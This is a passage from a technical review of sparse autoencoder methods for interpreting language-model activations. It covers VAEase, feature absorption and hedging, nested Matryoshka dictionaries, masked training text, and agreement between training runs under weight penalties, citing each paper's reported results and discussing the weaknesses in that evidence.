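to the loss, where $\gamma$ is the model's own estimate of its error, which it learns during training. If $\gamma = 0.01$ and the direction has length 1, one unneeded latent adds 50. The VAE can avoid this by shrinking the latent's direction to zero, but the direction is the same for all inputs, so the latent is then useless everywhere. A VAE therefore tends to use one fixed set of latents for all its data.

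VAEase multiplies each sampled value by $1 - \sigma_i$ before the decoder receives it. An unneeded latent has $\sigma_i$ near 1, so its output is almost zero. A needed latent has $\sigma_i$ near 0, and its value passes through almost unchanged. The cost of the noise becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\,(1-\sigma_i)^2\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}{2\gamma},$$

which is zero at both ends and largest at $\sigma_i = 0.5$. (One formula in the paper has $1-\sigma_i^2$ in place of $(1-\sigma_i)^2$, but the proof uses the correct factor.) The encoder sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each input, so a latent can be active on one text and silent on the next.

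Sparsity comes from the KL term. A latent with $\sigma_i = 0.01$ adds about 4.1 to this term, plus half its squared mean, so the total is 4.6 for a mean of 1 and 6.1 for a mean of 2. As reconstruction improves, $\gamma$ and the noise in active latents fall, and the part of each active latent's contribution that doesn't depend on its mean grows. The KL term therefore acts more and more like an L0 penalty, with no penalty weight to choose.

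Lu and colleagues prove two results about this loss. The first concerns data that lie on several surfaces of different dimensions, when there are at least as many latents as the sum of the surfaces' dimensions. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the best solution reconstructs the data almost perfectly, and on almost every input it has exactly as many active latents as that input's surface has dimensions. They also show that an ordinary VAE can't always do this. The theorem doesn't determine what each latent means. For example, a flat plane needs two latents, but any two independent directions within it would do.

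The second result compares the number of minima where training could get stuck. For one activation and a decoder whose directions are fixed at right angles, with only their scales free, VAEase has a single minimum apart from changes of sign. An SAE with a standard sparsity penalty can have $2^n$ separate minima for an activation with $n$ entries. This setting is much simpler than learning a dictionary from millions of activations.

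On synthetic data made of three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents for the respective subspaces, while a VAE used 13 for each. Lu and colleagues also took about 2.1 million 512-dimensional activations from Pythia, a language model.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
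| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had 12 per cent less error than TopK and 25 per cent fewer active latents. The advantage is large, but the table compares only one setting of each model and does not show how much results varied between training runs. All the models had only 300 latents, fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations, whereas SAEs meant for interpretability usually have more latents than dimensions. Lu and colleagues did not examine what the latents represented, which they considered outside the scope of their work.

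### Why the two variational models differ

Baker and Li's failure and VAEase's success do not contradict each other. Both encoders can learn a separate noise level for each latent and input, but the noise has different consequences:

- Baker and Li's model makes a hard selection after adding noise, so a latent with a mean of zero can push out a real one. VAEase has no such competition, and its gate silences noisy latents.
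- Baker and Li's code keeps $\sigma$ above about 0.05. In VAEase, the noise in active latents can shrink towards zero as reconstruction improves.
- Baker and Li give the KL term a fixed weight relative to reconstruction. VAEase learns that balance through $\gamma$.

The tests also differed in size, as Baker and Li used 2,048 latents for 512 dimensions and repeated their main comparisons 13 times, while VAEase had 300 latents for the same number of dimensions. Baker and Li cite VAEase but did not test it. A direct comparison would require training VAEase with several thousand latents and plotting its reconstruction against L0 alongside TopK's, with several seeds for each. It would also require checking the latents' interpretability, which could get worse even if VAEase kept its lead in reconstruction.

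## Feature absorption, nested dictionaries and masked text

A sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to activate fewer latents, which causes a problem when one feature implies another. For example, "short" starts with S, so the SAE can activate one fewer latent on this word if its "short" latent also adds the "starts with S" direction and its "starts with S" latent stays inactive. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this problem feature absorption. The reconstruction is equally good, but the "starts with S" latent now has an exception that is hard to guess from the words that do activate it.

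Training with nested dictionaries greatly reduces absorption but worsens a different distortion. Masking part of the training text may reduce absorption further, but the evidence is weak.

### Absorption and its relatives

Absorption is easy to confuse with three other faults.

| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A general latent is inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers | "Starts with S" is inactive on "short" |
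| Splitting | Several specific latents take the place of a general one | One latent for capital L and another for lower-case l |
| Composition | One latent represents a combination of independent features | "Red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle" |
| Hedging | A latent includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own | A latent for an HTML link attribute includes part of the direction for style sheets |

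Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found the two L latents from the table in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and both were easy to identify. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) treats splitting as more of a concern, because an SAE that has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general lacks a concept that the language model may use.

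Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and looks correct on most examples. It also gets worse in larger dictionaries because they have room for more specific latents, whereas hedging gets worse in smaller ones.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let $p$ be the direction of a general feature and $c$ the direction of a specific feature that occurs only when the general one does. Both are unit vectors, and they are orthogonal. The SAE has two latents, enough for both features, and it can represent the inputs in two ways.

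| Input | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | General latent 1 | General latent 1 |
| $p + c$ | General latent 1, specific latent 1 | Specific latent 1.41 |
| Active latents on $p + c$ | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on $p + c$ | 2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbed code, the specific latent has the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives $p + c$ when multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. The general latent's encoder row is $p - c$, which produces 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly, so an L1 or L0 penalty favours the absorbed one.

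Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move from the faithful code to the absorbed one gradually. They let the specific latent's direction be $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and the general latent's encoder row be $p - \delta c$. On $p + c$ the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

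$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty is proportional to $2 - \delta$, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. It falls to 1 in their version, and not to 1.41, because the absorbing direction is longer than 1. If the penalty takes account of the length, it is proportional to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

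A TopK or BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees a place among its active latents for reconstructing something else. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features, two of which formed a hierarchy.

Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy either. In another of their artificial datasets, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time. The general latent had a value of 1.00 when its feature was present alone, but 0.67 when both were present. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the strength of the general feature varied from input to input. A single latent with a fixed direction cannot adjust the proportions of two features, so the general latent stayed weakly active to correct the difference.

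Gaussian denoising can also favour absorption, because it penalises active latents much as an L0 penalty does. A JumpReLU SAE can switch off the general latent on $p + c$ by tilting its encoder row from $p$ to $p - 0.2c$ and setting its threshold to 0.9. The specific latent can use an encoder row equal to its direction, with a threshold of 1. Weak noise with variance $\sigma^2$ then adds $\sigma^2$ to the loss on $p + c$ under the absorbed code and $2\sigma^2$ under the faithful code. On $p$ alone, it adds $1.04\sigma^2$ under the absorbed code and $\sigma^2$ under the faithful code. The absorbed code therefore has lower loss overall if at least about 4 per cent of the inputs with $p$ also contain $c$.

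With plain ReLU and no biases, this advantage disappears. The encoder rows of the absorbed code need a squared length of 2 to switch the latents on and off correctly, so the noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to the loss on both inputs. With the faithful code, it adds $2\sigma^2$ on $p + c$ and $1.5\sigma^2$ on $p$. These calculations do not come from a published paper, and no experiment seems to have tested them.

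### The first-letter test

Real language models do not come with a list of features, but the first letter of a word is a known property that can stand in for one. The test in *A is for Absorption* has four steps:

1. The language model reads a prompt with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. The researcher records the activation at the new word's own token.
2. A linear probe learns to recognise each first letter from the raw activations.
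3. The researcher finds the main latents for each letter, starting with the one that predicts it best. Another latent joins the group if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and counts as a case of splitting.
4. The researcher looks at words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is inactive, and estimates how much each remaining latent contributes to the model's correct answer. The word counts as absorbed if one latent contributes much more than any other and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's.

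The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

The example of "short" came from this test, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A second latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this second latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Doing so had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, so the model was using the letter information in that latent.

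Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents that were seldom wrong when active but missed many words. At a high L0, the latents missed fewer words but were active on more words starting with other letters. The latents did not perform as well as the linear probe at any setting.

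The original measure probably underestimates absorption because it omits partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already copied the letter from the word's token to the position where it will answer. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore replaces the fourth step with a geometric one, which compares the latents' contributions along the probe's direction and works at any layer.

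Later papers change the test further. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it from letters to families of concepts, and includes a letter only if its raw-activation probe has an F1 score above 0.6. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter if the latent's F1 score is above 0.4. These differences make absorption rates hard to compare across papers. The random error of the absorption measure is also unknown.

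### How nested dictionaries work

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and divides them into dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might contain the first 2,048 latents, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each of these must reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

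$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Versions that use an L1 penalty add it for each dictionary.

In the two-feature example, suppose the small dictionary contains only the general latent and the large one contains both. On $p + c$, the absorbed code leaves the general latent inactive, so the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. The faithful code reconstructs $p$ and has an error of 1. The large dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly with either code, so the nested loss is lower by 1 for the faithful code. An L1 penalty on both dictionaries favours absorption, which lowers L1 by 1 in the small dictionary and by 0.59 in the large one. Ignoring shrinkage, absorption gives a lower total loss only if $\lambda$ is above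 about 0.63.

Noa Nabeshima's write-up, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cites nested dropout, a 2014 method, as an inspiration. Nested dropout keeps the first $m$ hidden units and drops the rest, for a random $m$. Ordinary dropout on the latents can reward duplicates. With a fixed order, an earlier latent is always present when a later one is, so a later copy can never replace the earlier latent. Nabeshima's version computes ten losses at each training step, one for the full dictionary and nine for random prefixes of it. It also moves the latents that contribute most to reconstruction towards the front.

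### What nesting achieves

Bussmann and colleagues first trained SAEs on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree. In the ordinary SAE, general latents were inactive when their more specific features were present. The Matryoshka SAE learned the true directions almost exactly, and its general latents stayed active.

Nabeshima compared SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was often inactive on Lily and Sue, which had their own latents. With 25,000 latents, the closest match in an ordinary SAE was active only on variants of "she". A Matryoshka SAE of the same size had separate latents for the names, but also a latent whose values had a 0.98 correlation with those of the female-word latent in the 300-latent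 SAE.

The main test used a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B activations, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries and BatchTopK selection. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the ordinary SAE needed three. Automated interpretability scores were about the same for both.

The difference in absorption is so large that it is unlikely to be random variation, and the Matryoshka SAE also had less absorption at other values of L0. Bussmann and colleagues report large gains on SCR and TPP too, but Chanin's later audit found both measures unreliable. Sparse probing provides better evidence, and in Bussmann and colleagues' results Matryoshka SAEs beat ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on it at every L0.

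Reconstruction got slightly worse, with explained variance at an L0 of 40 falling from 72 to 70 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable, because an SAE that stops absorbing features needs more latents to represent the same input. The damage to the language model's predictions was about the same as with ordinary SAEs at higher values of L0, though not at the lowest. Training took about 50 per cent longer.

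The number and weighting of the dictionaries change this trade-off. With three dictionaries, the model's predictions worsened less but absorption increased. With ten, absorption decreased slightly, but the predictions and automated interpretability scores were much worse. Giving more weight to the full dictionary's loss also improved predictions and increased absorption.

The benefits seem to depend on the kind of feature. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on a model trained on chess games, where the board state provides known features. Matryoshka SAEs found these features about as well as other SAEs at low L0 and slightly less well at high L0. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiments, Matryoshka SAEs were among the SAEs that missed most of the true features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not ensure that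 different training runs learn the same features.

### Hedging in the smaller dictionaries

The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE have too few latents for all the features, which causes hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute hedging to the reconstruction error and absorption to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for the two features in the example, and 20 per cent of the inputs with $p$ also contain $c$. If the latent's direction is $p$, the SAE always misses $c$, so the average squared error on inputs with $p$ is 0.20. Without biases, the best single direction is proportional to $p + 0.24c$, which reduces the error to 0.15. This direction adds a small error on inputs that contain only $p$ but captures part of $c$ when it is present. The trained SAE in *Feature Hedging* learned almost this mixture, with a component along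 $c$ about a quarter as large as the component along $p$.

A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a pure one. When the second feature tended to occur without the first, the latent took on a negative component of it. When the features were independent, the latent did not mix them, but the decoder bias took on part of the missing one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found much the same patterns when L0 was too low. In both cases, the SAE lacks a latent for a feature that is present, either because none exists or because the limit on active latents excludes it.

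To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues made two copies of a trained SAE, added 64 latents to one and trained both further on the same text. If an old latent's direction had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how much the old latents' directions changed along the new ones and subtracted the change along random directions. Hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with size but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

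The style-sheet example in the table came from such an experiment. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and it learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most along the new direction responded to an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets.

Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to cancel the two effects by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. With one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the small dictionary gave an almost perfect result. A weight of zero led to absorption, and training the small dictionary on its own led to hedging.

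Chanin and colleagues then tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries and ten training runs per setting. Results were best when each dictionary had about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. Sparse probing and splitting were better than with equal weights or no nesting, and absorption remained low. TPP also improved, but SCR was better with more weight on the small dictionaries, and they could not explain why the two metrics disagreed. One set of weights cannot balance every pair of features, because the right balance depends on how often the two features occur together.

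### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach, giving each general latent its own group of 16 or 64 specific latents. At most one latent in the group can be active, and only when the general latent is. A latent for "dog", for example, could have specific latents for breeds. The specific latent doesn't need to include the general direction, because the general latent always adds it.

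On Gemma 2 2B, this design had less first-letter absorption than a TopK SAE, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. The latents also depended less on language. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active latents at the end of a sentence with those for its translation. For English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE.

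The new design also reconstructed activations much better, but this comparison is less fair because the SAE can have up to 64 active latents, 32 general and 32 specific, while a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ has only 32. The design does not prevent one general latent from absorbing another, since only the specific latents depend on a parent.

Absorption also shows up as similarity between feature directions. In the two-feature example, the absorbing direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, so penalties on similar directions, discussed in a later section, also discourage absorption.

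### Masking words during training

*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, by Vivek Narayanaswamy, Kowshik Thopalli and colleagues, changes the text instead of the SAE. Each token has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by "..." before the language model processes the passage. The SAE then trains on the resulting activations with its usual loss. This is augmentation rather than denoising, because the SAE never receives the activations of the original text.

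Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK selection and 4,096 latents on the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. Each cell in the table gives the result without masking, then the result with it. Higher absorption scores are better in this paper, so a score of 86.1 presumably means that 13.9 per cent of the words were absorbed.

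| Measure and model | L0 of 20 | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption score, Pythia | 86.1, 88.5 | 91.6, 93.5 | 94.7, 96.4 | 97.4, 98.0 |
| Absorption score, Gemma | 90.8, 94.6 | 97.4, 98.8 | 99.0, 97.3 | 99.2, 99.0 |
| Explained variance, Pythia | 72.2, 71.3 | 77.4, 76.9 | 82.3, 82.4 | 87.8, 88.8 |
| Explained variance, Gemma | 53.5, 53.1 | 59.0, 59.4 | 64.5, 64.8 | 69.9, 71.1 |

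Absorption fell in six of the eight settings, most at an L0 of 20. On Gemma, the share of absorbed words rose from about 1.0 to 2.7 per cent at an L0 of 80, and very slightly at 160. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that masking helps less at a high L0 because there is little absorption left to remove. This can explain a smaller benefit, but not an increase in absorption.

The paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars, so the reversal and some of the gains may be due to chance. If masking did nothing and the results were independent, at least six out of eight would still favour it about 14 per cent of the time. A separate test on Pythia at an L0 of 20 makes a real effect more likely. The absorption score rose from 86.1 without masking to 87.4, 88.5 and 89.6 with 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the tokens masked. Explained variance fell over the same range, from 72.2 to 69.5.

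These SAEs were also small, with 4,096 latents compared with the 65,536 that Bussmann and colleagues used. Absorption tends to be worse in wider dictionaries, so there was less of it to remove. Hedging should be severe at this size, and the first-letter test does not measure it.

### The other benchmarks

The next table gives the change due to masking, in percentage points. The last column gives the smallest score difference that is reliable according to Chanin's audit.

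| Measure and model | L0 of 20 | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, Pythia | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.1 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| Sparse probing, Gemma | −0.3 | +4.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| TPP, Pythia | +2.3 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 8.3 |
| TPP, Gemma | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −1.6 | 8.3 |
| SCR, Pythia | +0.5 | −0.8 | +7.5 | +11.8 | 3.1 |
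| SCR, Gemma | −1.5 | +7.1 | −0.5 | +4.3 | 3.1 |

None of the TPP changes comes near the threshold, and half are negative. Four of the SCR gains exceed it. However, the thresholds do not account for differences between training runs, and they depend on the number of latents removed, which the masking paper does not report. More fundamentally, better SAEs can score worse on SCR. The largest gain, 11.8 points, occurred where the unmasked SAE scored an unusually low 8.4, compared with 25.8 at an L0 of 40. These results are therefore weak evidence that masking isolates concepts better.

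The sparse probing range in the last column covers tests with one latent and with five. Only the gain of 4.0 on Gemma exceeds both thresholds, and Gemma's scores fell slightly at the other three values of L0.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained probes on the latents and tested them on eight datasets whose texts differed systematically from the training examples. At an L0 of 20, the average area under the ROC curve, which is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 for perfect separation, rose by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma. This is the most useful of the additional results, because SAE probes are known to be weak on such data. But it covers only one L0, and probes on the raw activations still did better.

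### Why would masking other words help?

Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that features absorb one another because they often occur together, and that masking breaks up this co-occurrence by changing the context. This argument doesn't fit the first-letter test, which uses the activation at the word's own token. "Short" starts with S whatever the surrounding words are, so masking its neighbours leaves both the "short" feature and the "starts with S" feature in place. Masking "short" itself removes both, because the SAE then receives the activation for "...".

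In the two-feature example, masking 30 per cent of the tokens makes $p$ alone and $p + c$ each 30 per cent rarer. The ratio between the two kinds of input stays the same, and the specific feature still never occurs without the general one, so the absorbed code still has the lower loss. If masking does improve the score, it must do so for some other reason.

One possible explanation is that BatchTopK shares its active latents across a batch. The token "..." carries little information and probably needs few latents, which leaves more for the real words. If masked positions used none, each real word would get an average of $20/0.7$, or about 29, at an L0 of 20. The threshold BatchTopK learns during training would then allow a similar number on ordinary text, and SAEs with a higher L0 have less absorption.

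The absorption scores fit this explanation fairly well. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the unmasked results at L0 values of 20 and 40 gives a score of 89.0 for Pythia at an L0 of 29, close to the 88.5 with masking. The same calculation for Gemma gives 94.2, compared with 94.6 with masking. Explained variance fits less well. The extra latents should have raised it to about 75 per cent on Pythia, but it was 71.3 per cent. If the explanation is right, masking must also harm reconstruction in some other way, perhaps because the SAE sees fewer real words and many unnatural contexts.

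Masking may also turn full absorption into partial absorption. If changing the context makes the strengths of the general and specific features vary more, the general latent would stay weakly active, as it did in the artificial data. A score that counts only full absorption would then improve, even though the specific latent would still contain most of the general direction.

The original argument is more plausible for features that depend on context. The word "plaintiff" nearly always appears in legal text, so a latent for the word could absorb part of a feature for legal writing. Hiding the neighbouring words might weaken the legal feature while leaving the word intact, so the two would occur together less often. The first-letter test cannot detect this benefit. A better experiment would measure absorption of context-dependent features, repeat each training run several times, and compare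 SAEs trained with and without masking at the same L0 on ordinary text.

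## Weight penalties and agreement between training runs

The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, strongly affects which features the SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. Only 42 per cent of the latents appeared in both. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. These results suggest that training does not reliably find the features a network uses.

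Penalties on the SAE's weights can increase agreement between training runs many times over, but they may do so mainly by disabling most of the latents. Agreement is also imperfect evidence that a latent captures a real feature.

### How to measure agreement

Two SAEs can learn the same latents in a different order, so comparing them requires pairing their latents first. The usual tool is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose run it once on the encoder rows and once on the feature directions. They count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

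Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, use an average instead of a cut-off. For two dictionaries of $m$ latents, with directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, their pairwise mean correlation coefficient is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}) \rvert,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The score is 1 if both dictionaries contain the same directions, whatever their order or sign.

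A simpler measure takes each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other SAE and averages the results. The table shows how the two measures can differ for a pair of SAEs with three latents each.

| | SAE B, latent 1 | SAE B, latent 2 | SAE B, latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A, latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SAE A, latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SAE A, latent 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

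SAE A has two near-copies of a feature that SAE B stores once. The simple average counts the match for both copies and comes to 0.68, while PW-MCC counts it for only one and comes to 0.50. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs most latents in real SAEs with their nearest neighbour, so the choice between the two measures usually makes little difference.

The score expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, the highest absolute cosine between a random direction and any of 16,384 other random directions is typically about 0.18. In eight dimensions, with only 16 other directions, it is about 0.68.

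### Which latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and on average about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs tended to have higher automated interpretability scores, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its matched latent in another SAE was only 0.10. Training with a single seed therefore misses interpretable latents that a different seed would have produced.

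In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gleb Gerasimov, Timofei Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often individual latents recur across runs. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This share averaged about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

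Setting the stable latents to zero damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than setting four times as many unstable ones to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents. They also tended to respond to the spelling of words. The term "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions and 11 per cent of those for stable latents.

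As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. This would be expected if a feature has no preferred set of directions, as in the earlier example of days arranged in a circle. Two runs can then learn the same structure but divide it into different directions.

### Does TopK help or hurt?

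On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, where TopK and BatchTopK had the highest agreement of seven kinds of SAE. TopK reached a PW-MCC of 0.80.

That figure is a best case, because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement fell as the number of latents or $k$ increased, and rose with longer training.

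Dead latents may also contribute to the conflict. Paulo and Belrose suggested this, and *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) repeats the suggestion without testing it. A dead latent stays near its random starting point, so it has no real match in another run. If 80 per cent of latents match with a cosine of 0.8 and the rest are dead, with best cosines of about 0.1, the average is only 0.66.

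Agreement also depends on how often latents are active. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest group of latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most frequent group had 0.96. Low agreement also occurs outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average matched cosine of about 0.35 for SAEs on networks that solve physics equations.

### The case for making agreement a goal

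Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report agreement and design SAEs to increase it. Their practical reason is that people spend a lot of effort describing latents, and the descriptions are useless for the next SAE if its latents are different. Anyone who steers a model with a latent, or explains a computation using several latents, also assumes that those latents are not just accidents of one training run.

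Song and colleagues also argue that a unique answer can exist even when there are more latents than dimensions. Their argument uses the spark condition, which holds when no two codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of activations using $k$ latents per activation, they must be identical apart from order and scale. Song and colleagues conclude that TopK training aims at exactly these conditions.

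The theorem is a long way from practice. It guarantees uniqueness from a set of

$$k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

activations. For $m = 16{,}384$, the size of the SAEs in their Pythia experiment, this is about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ even with $k = 2$, while the experiment used 500 million tokens. Smaller samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that they are. Real SAEs also never reach zero error, and the theorem doesn't say whether gradient descent would find the unique solution.

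In Song and colleagues' first synthetic test, with 16 features in eight dimensions, the directions learned by a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions they were matched to. A standard SAE scored 0.63, which is about what random directions would score in so few dimensions. PW-MCC rose along with the match to the true features during training, so they recommend it as a substitute when the true features are unknown.

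### What a weight penalty does

A weight penalty adds the size of the SAE's own weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w \big( \lVert W_{\mathrm{enc}} \rVert_p^p + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_p^p \big).$$

The term in brackets is the sum of the weights' absolute values when $p = 1$ (an L1 weight penalty) and the sum of their squares when $p = 2$ (an L2 weight penalty). A weight penalty doesn't depend on the input, unlike the usual L1 penalty on latent values.

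If the feature directions can have any length, an L2 weight penalty fixes the scale of each latent, because the penalty is lowest when the encoder row and the feature direction are equally long. If the directions have unit length, L2 affects only the encoder. An L1 weight penalty still affects the decoder by favouring directions that use few neurons, because the absolute values of a unit-length direction's entries add up to 1 if it lies along one neuron and to 10 if it spreads equally over 100.

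Like noise on the inputs, L2 removes any part of the encoder row at right angles to the feature direction unless it helps reconstruction. It also shrinks $a$, the length of the part along the feature direction. Consider a single latent without biases that should be active on a share $f$ of inputs, with a mean square of $A$ when active. The average loss is $(1-a)^2 fA + \lambda_w a^2$, which is smallest at

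$$a = \frac{fA}{fA + \lambda_w}.$$

With $\lambda_w = 0.0001$ and $A = 1$, a latent that is active on 1 per cent of inputs keeps 99 per cent of its strength. One that is active on 0.01 per cent keeps half, and one that is active on 0.001 per cent keeps 9 per cent. In a TopK SAE, a weakened latent also reaches the top $k$ less often, which lowers $f$ and weakens it further. An L2 weight penalty should therefore kill rare latents first. (This calculation does not come from a published paper, and the exact numbers depend on the scale of the activations.)

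### Results on Pythia

Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook tested both penalties in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They began with images of handwritten digits, using unit-length directions and encoder rows initialised to match them. Without a penalty, 1.7 per cent of live latents met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of shared, compared with 14.1 per cent under an L1 weight penalty and 22.5 per cent under L2.

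Their main experiment applied an L2 weight penalty to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M activations, with $\lambda_w = 0.0001$, three seeds, and $k$ between 40 and 320. They count a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder row and its feature direction is above 0.1, whether or not it ever activates.

| Result | No penalty | L2 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents that are strictly shared | under 2% | about 35% |
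| Average best cosine of live latents | at most 0.32 | about 0.7 |
| Live latents with a best cosine above 0.7 | under 10% | about 50% |
| Number of live latents at $k = 40$ | 16,384 | 1,699 |

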